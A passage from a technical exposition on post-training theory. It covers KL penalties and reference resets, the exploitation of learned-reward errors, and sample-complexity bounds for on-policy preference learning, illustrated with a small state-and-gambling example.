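A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can also slow learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the expected number of attempts needed to produce a best answer. It constructs a case where the starting model needs at most six attempts, but a standard training method drives the probability of the best answer almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the loss that the user will accept. The penalty does not prevent this, because a penalty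 weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy is too weak to stop the collapse.

Huang and colleagues prove that regularly resetting the reference to the latest policy mitigates the problem. Each stage can then have a strong penalty while the policy still improves from stage to stage. They take the reward as given, which is reasonable for tasks where a program can check the answer. But a learned reward can contain errors, and their theory does not account for how resets weaken protection against those errors. If λ = 1 and the reward stays the same, ten stages can make an answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was in the training data. The policy then has no more protection than a single weak penalty would give.

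### Collecting data from the current policy

Fresh data can correct the reward where the agent now goes. For example, an agent that maximises the earlier learned reward (3, 2, 0, 0) stays in state 1 forever, so all new data concern that pair. The average error on the new data is 2 instead of 0.02, and one round of relabelling reveals the mistake. If the developer then trained only on the new data, nothing would constrain the reward for gambling. Keeping the old data avoids this, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that combining all rounds works best.

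Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this process can be very efficient. They study a version of DPO that samples each new batch of answers from the current policy. Once a batch is large enough, the next policy is closer to the target and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. The next table shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε, leaving out constants. C is a coverage coefficient for the initial policy.

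| Source of the answers | Comparisons needed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy only, at least | C/ε² | 100 C | 10,000 C |
| Current policy in each round | C log(1/ε) | 2.3 C | 4.6 C |

Using fresh data reduces the amount of data needed for precision but not the amount needed initially for coverage, since C appears in both rows and can be exponentially large. The theorem also assumes that people's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the target policy has a simple form with known features.

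Wu and colleagues give a guarantee for a different procedure. In each round, people compare one answer from the current policy with one from the reference, and the developer fits the reward and uses it without adjusting for uncertainty. The total loss over T rounds grows only with log T, because the penalty keeps every candidate policy close to the reference, so each policy keeps producing data about all the answers that matter. However, the bound includes a factor of exp(1/λ), which again becomes very large when the penalty is weak.

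Wu and colleagues also prove that a fixed dataset can suffice, with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. This is consistent with the 1/ε² in the table because they measure the loss in penalised reward, which is roughly the square of the error in the policy's parameters.

Both results depend on policies that keep trying every answer. Otherwise, fresh data correct rewards that are too high but may never correct rewards that are too low. Suppose that gambling from state 1 has a learned reward of 0 instead of 2. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in state 1 forever, so all new data come from staying, which gives 1 as predicted. The average error on these data is zero, but the agent earns 2 instead of 3. It would have to gamble occasionally, despite the lower learned reward, to discover the mistake.
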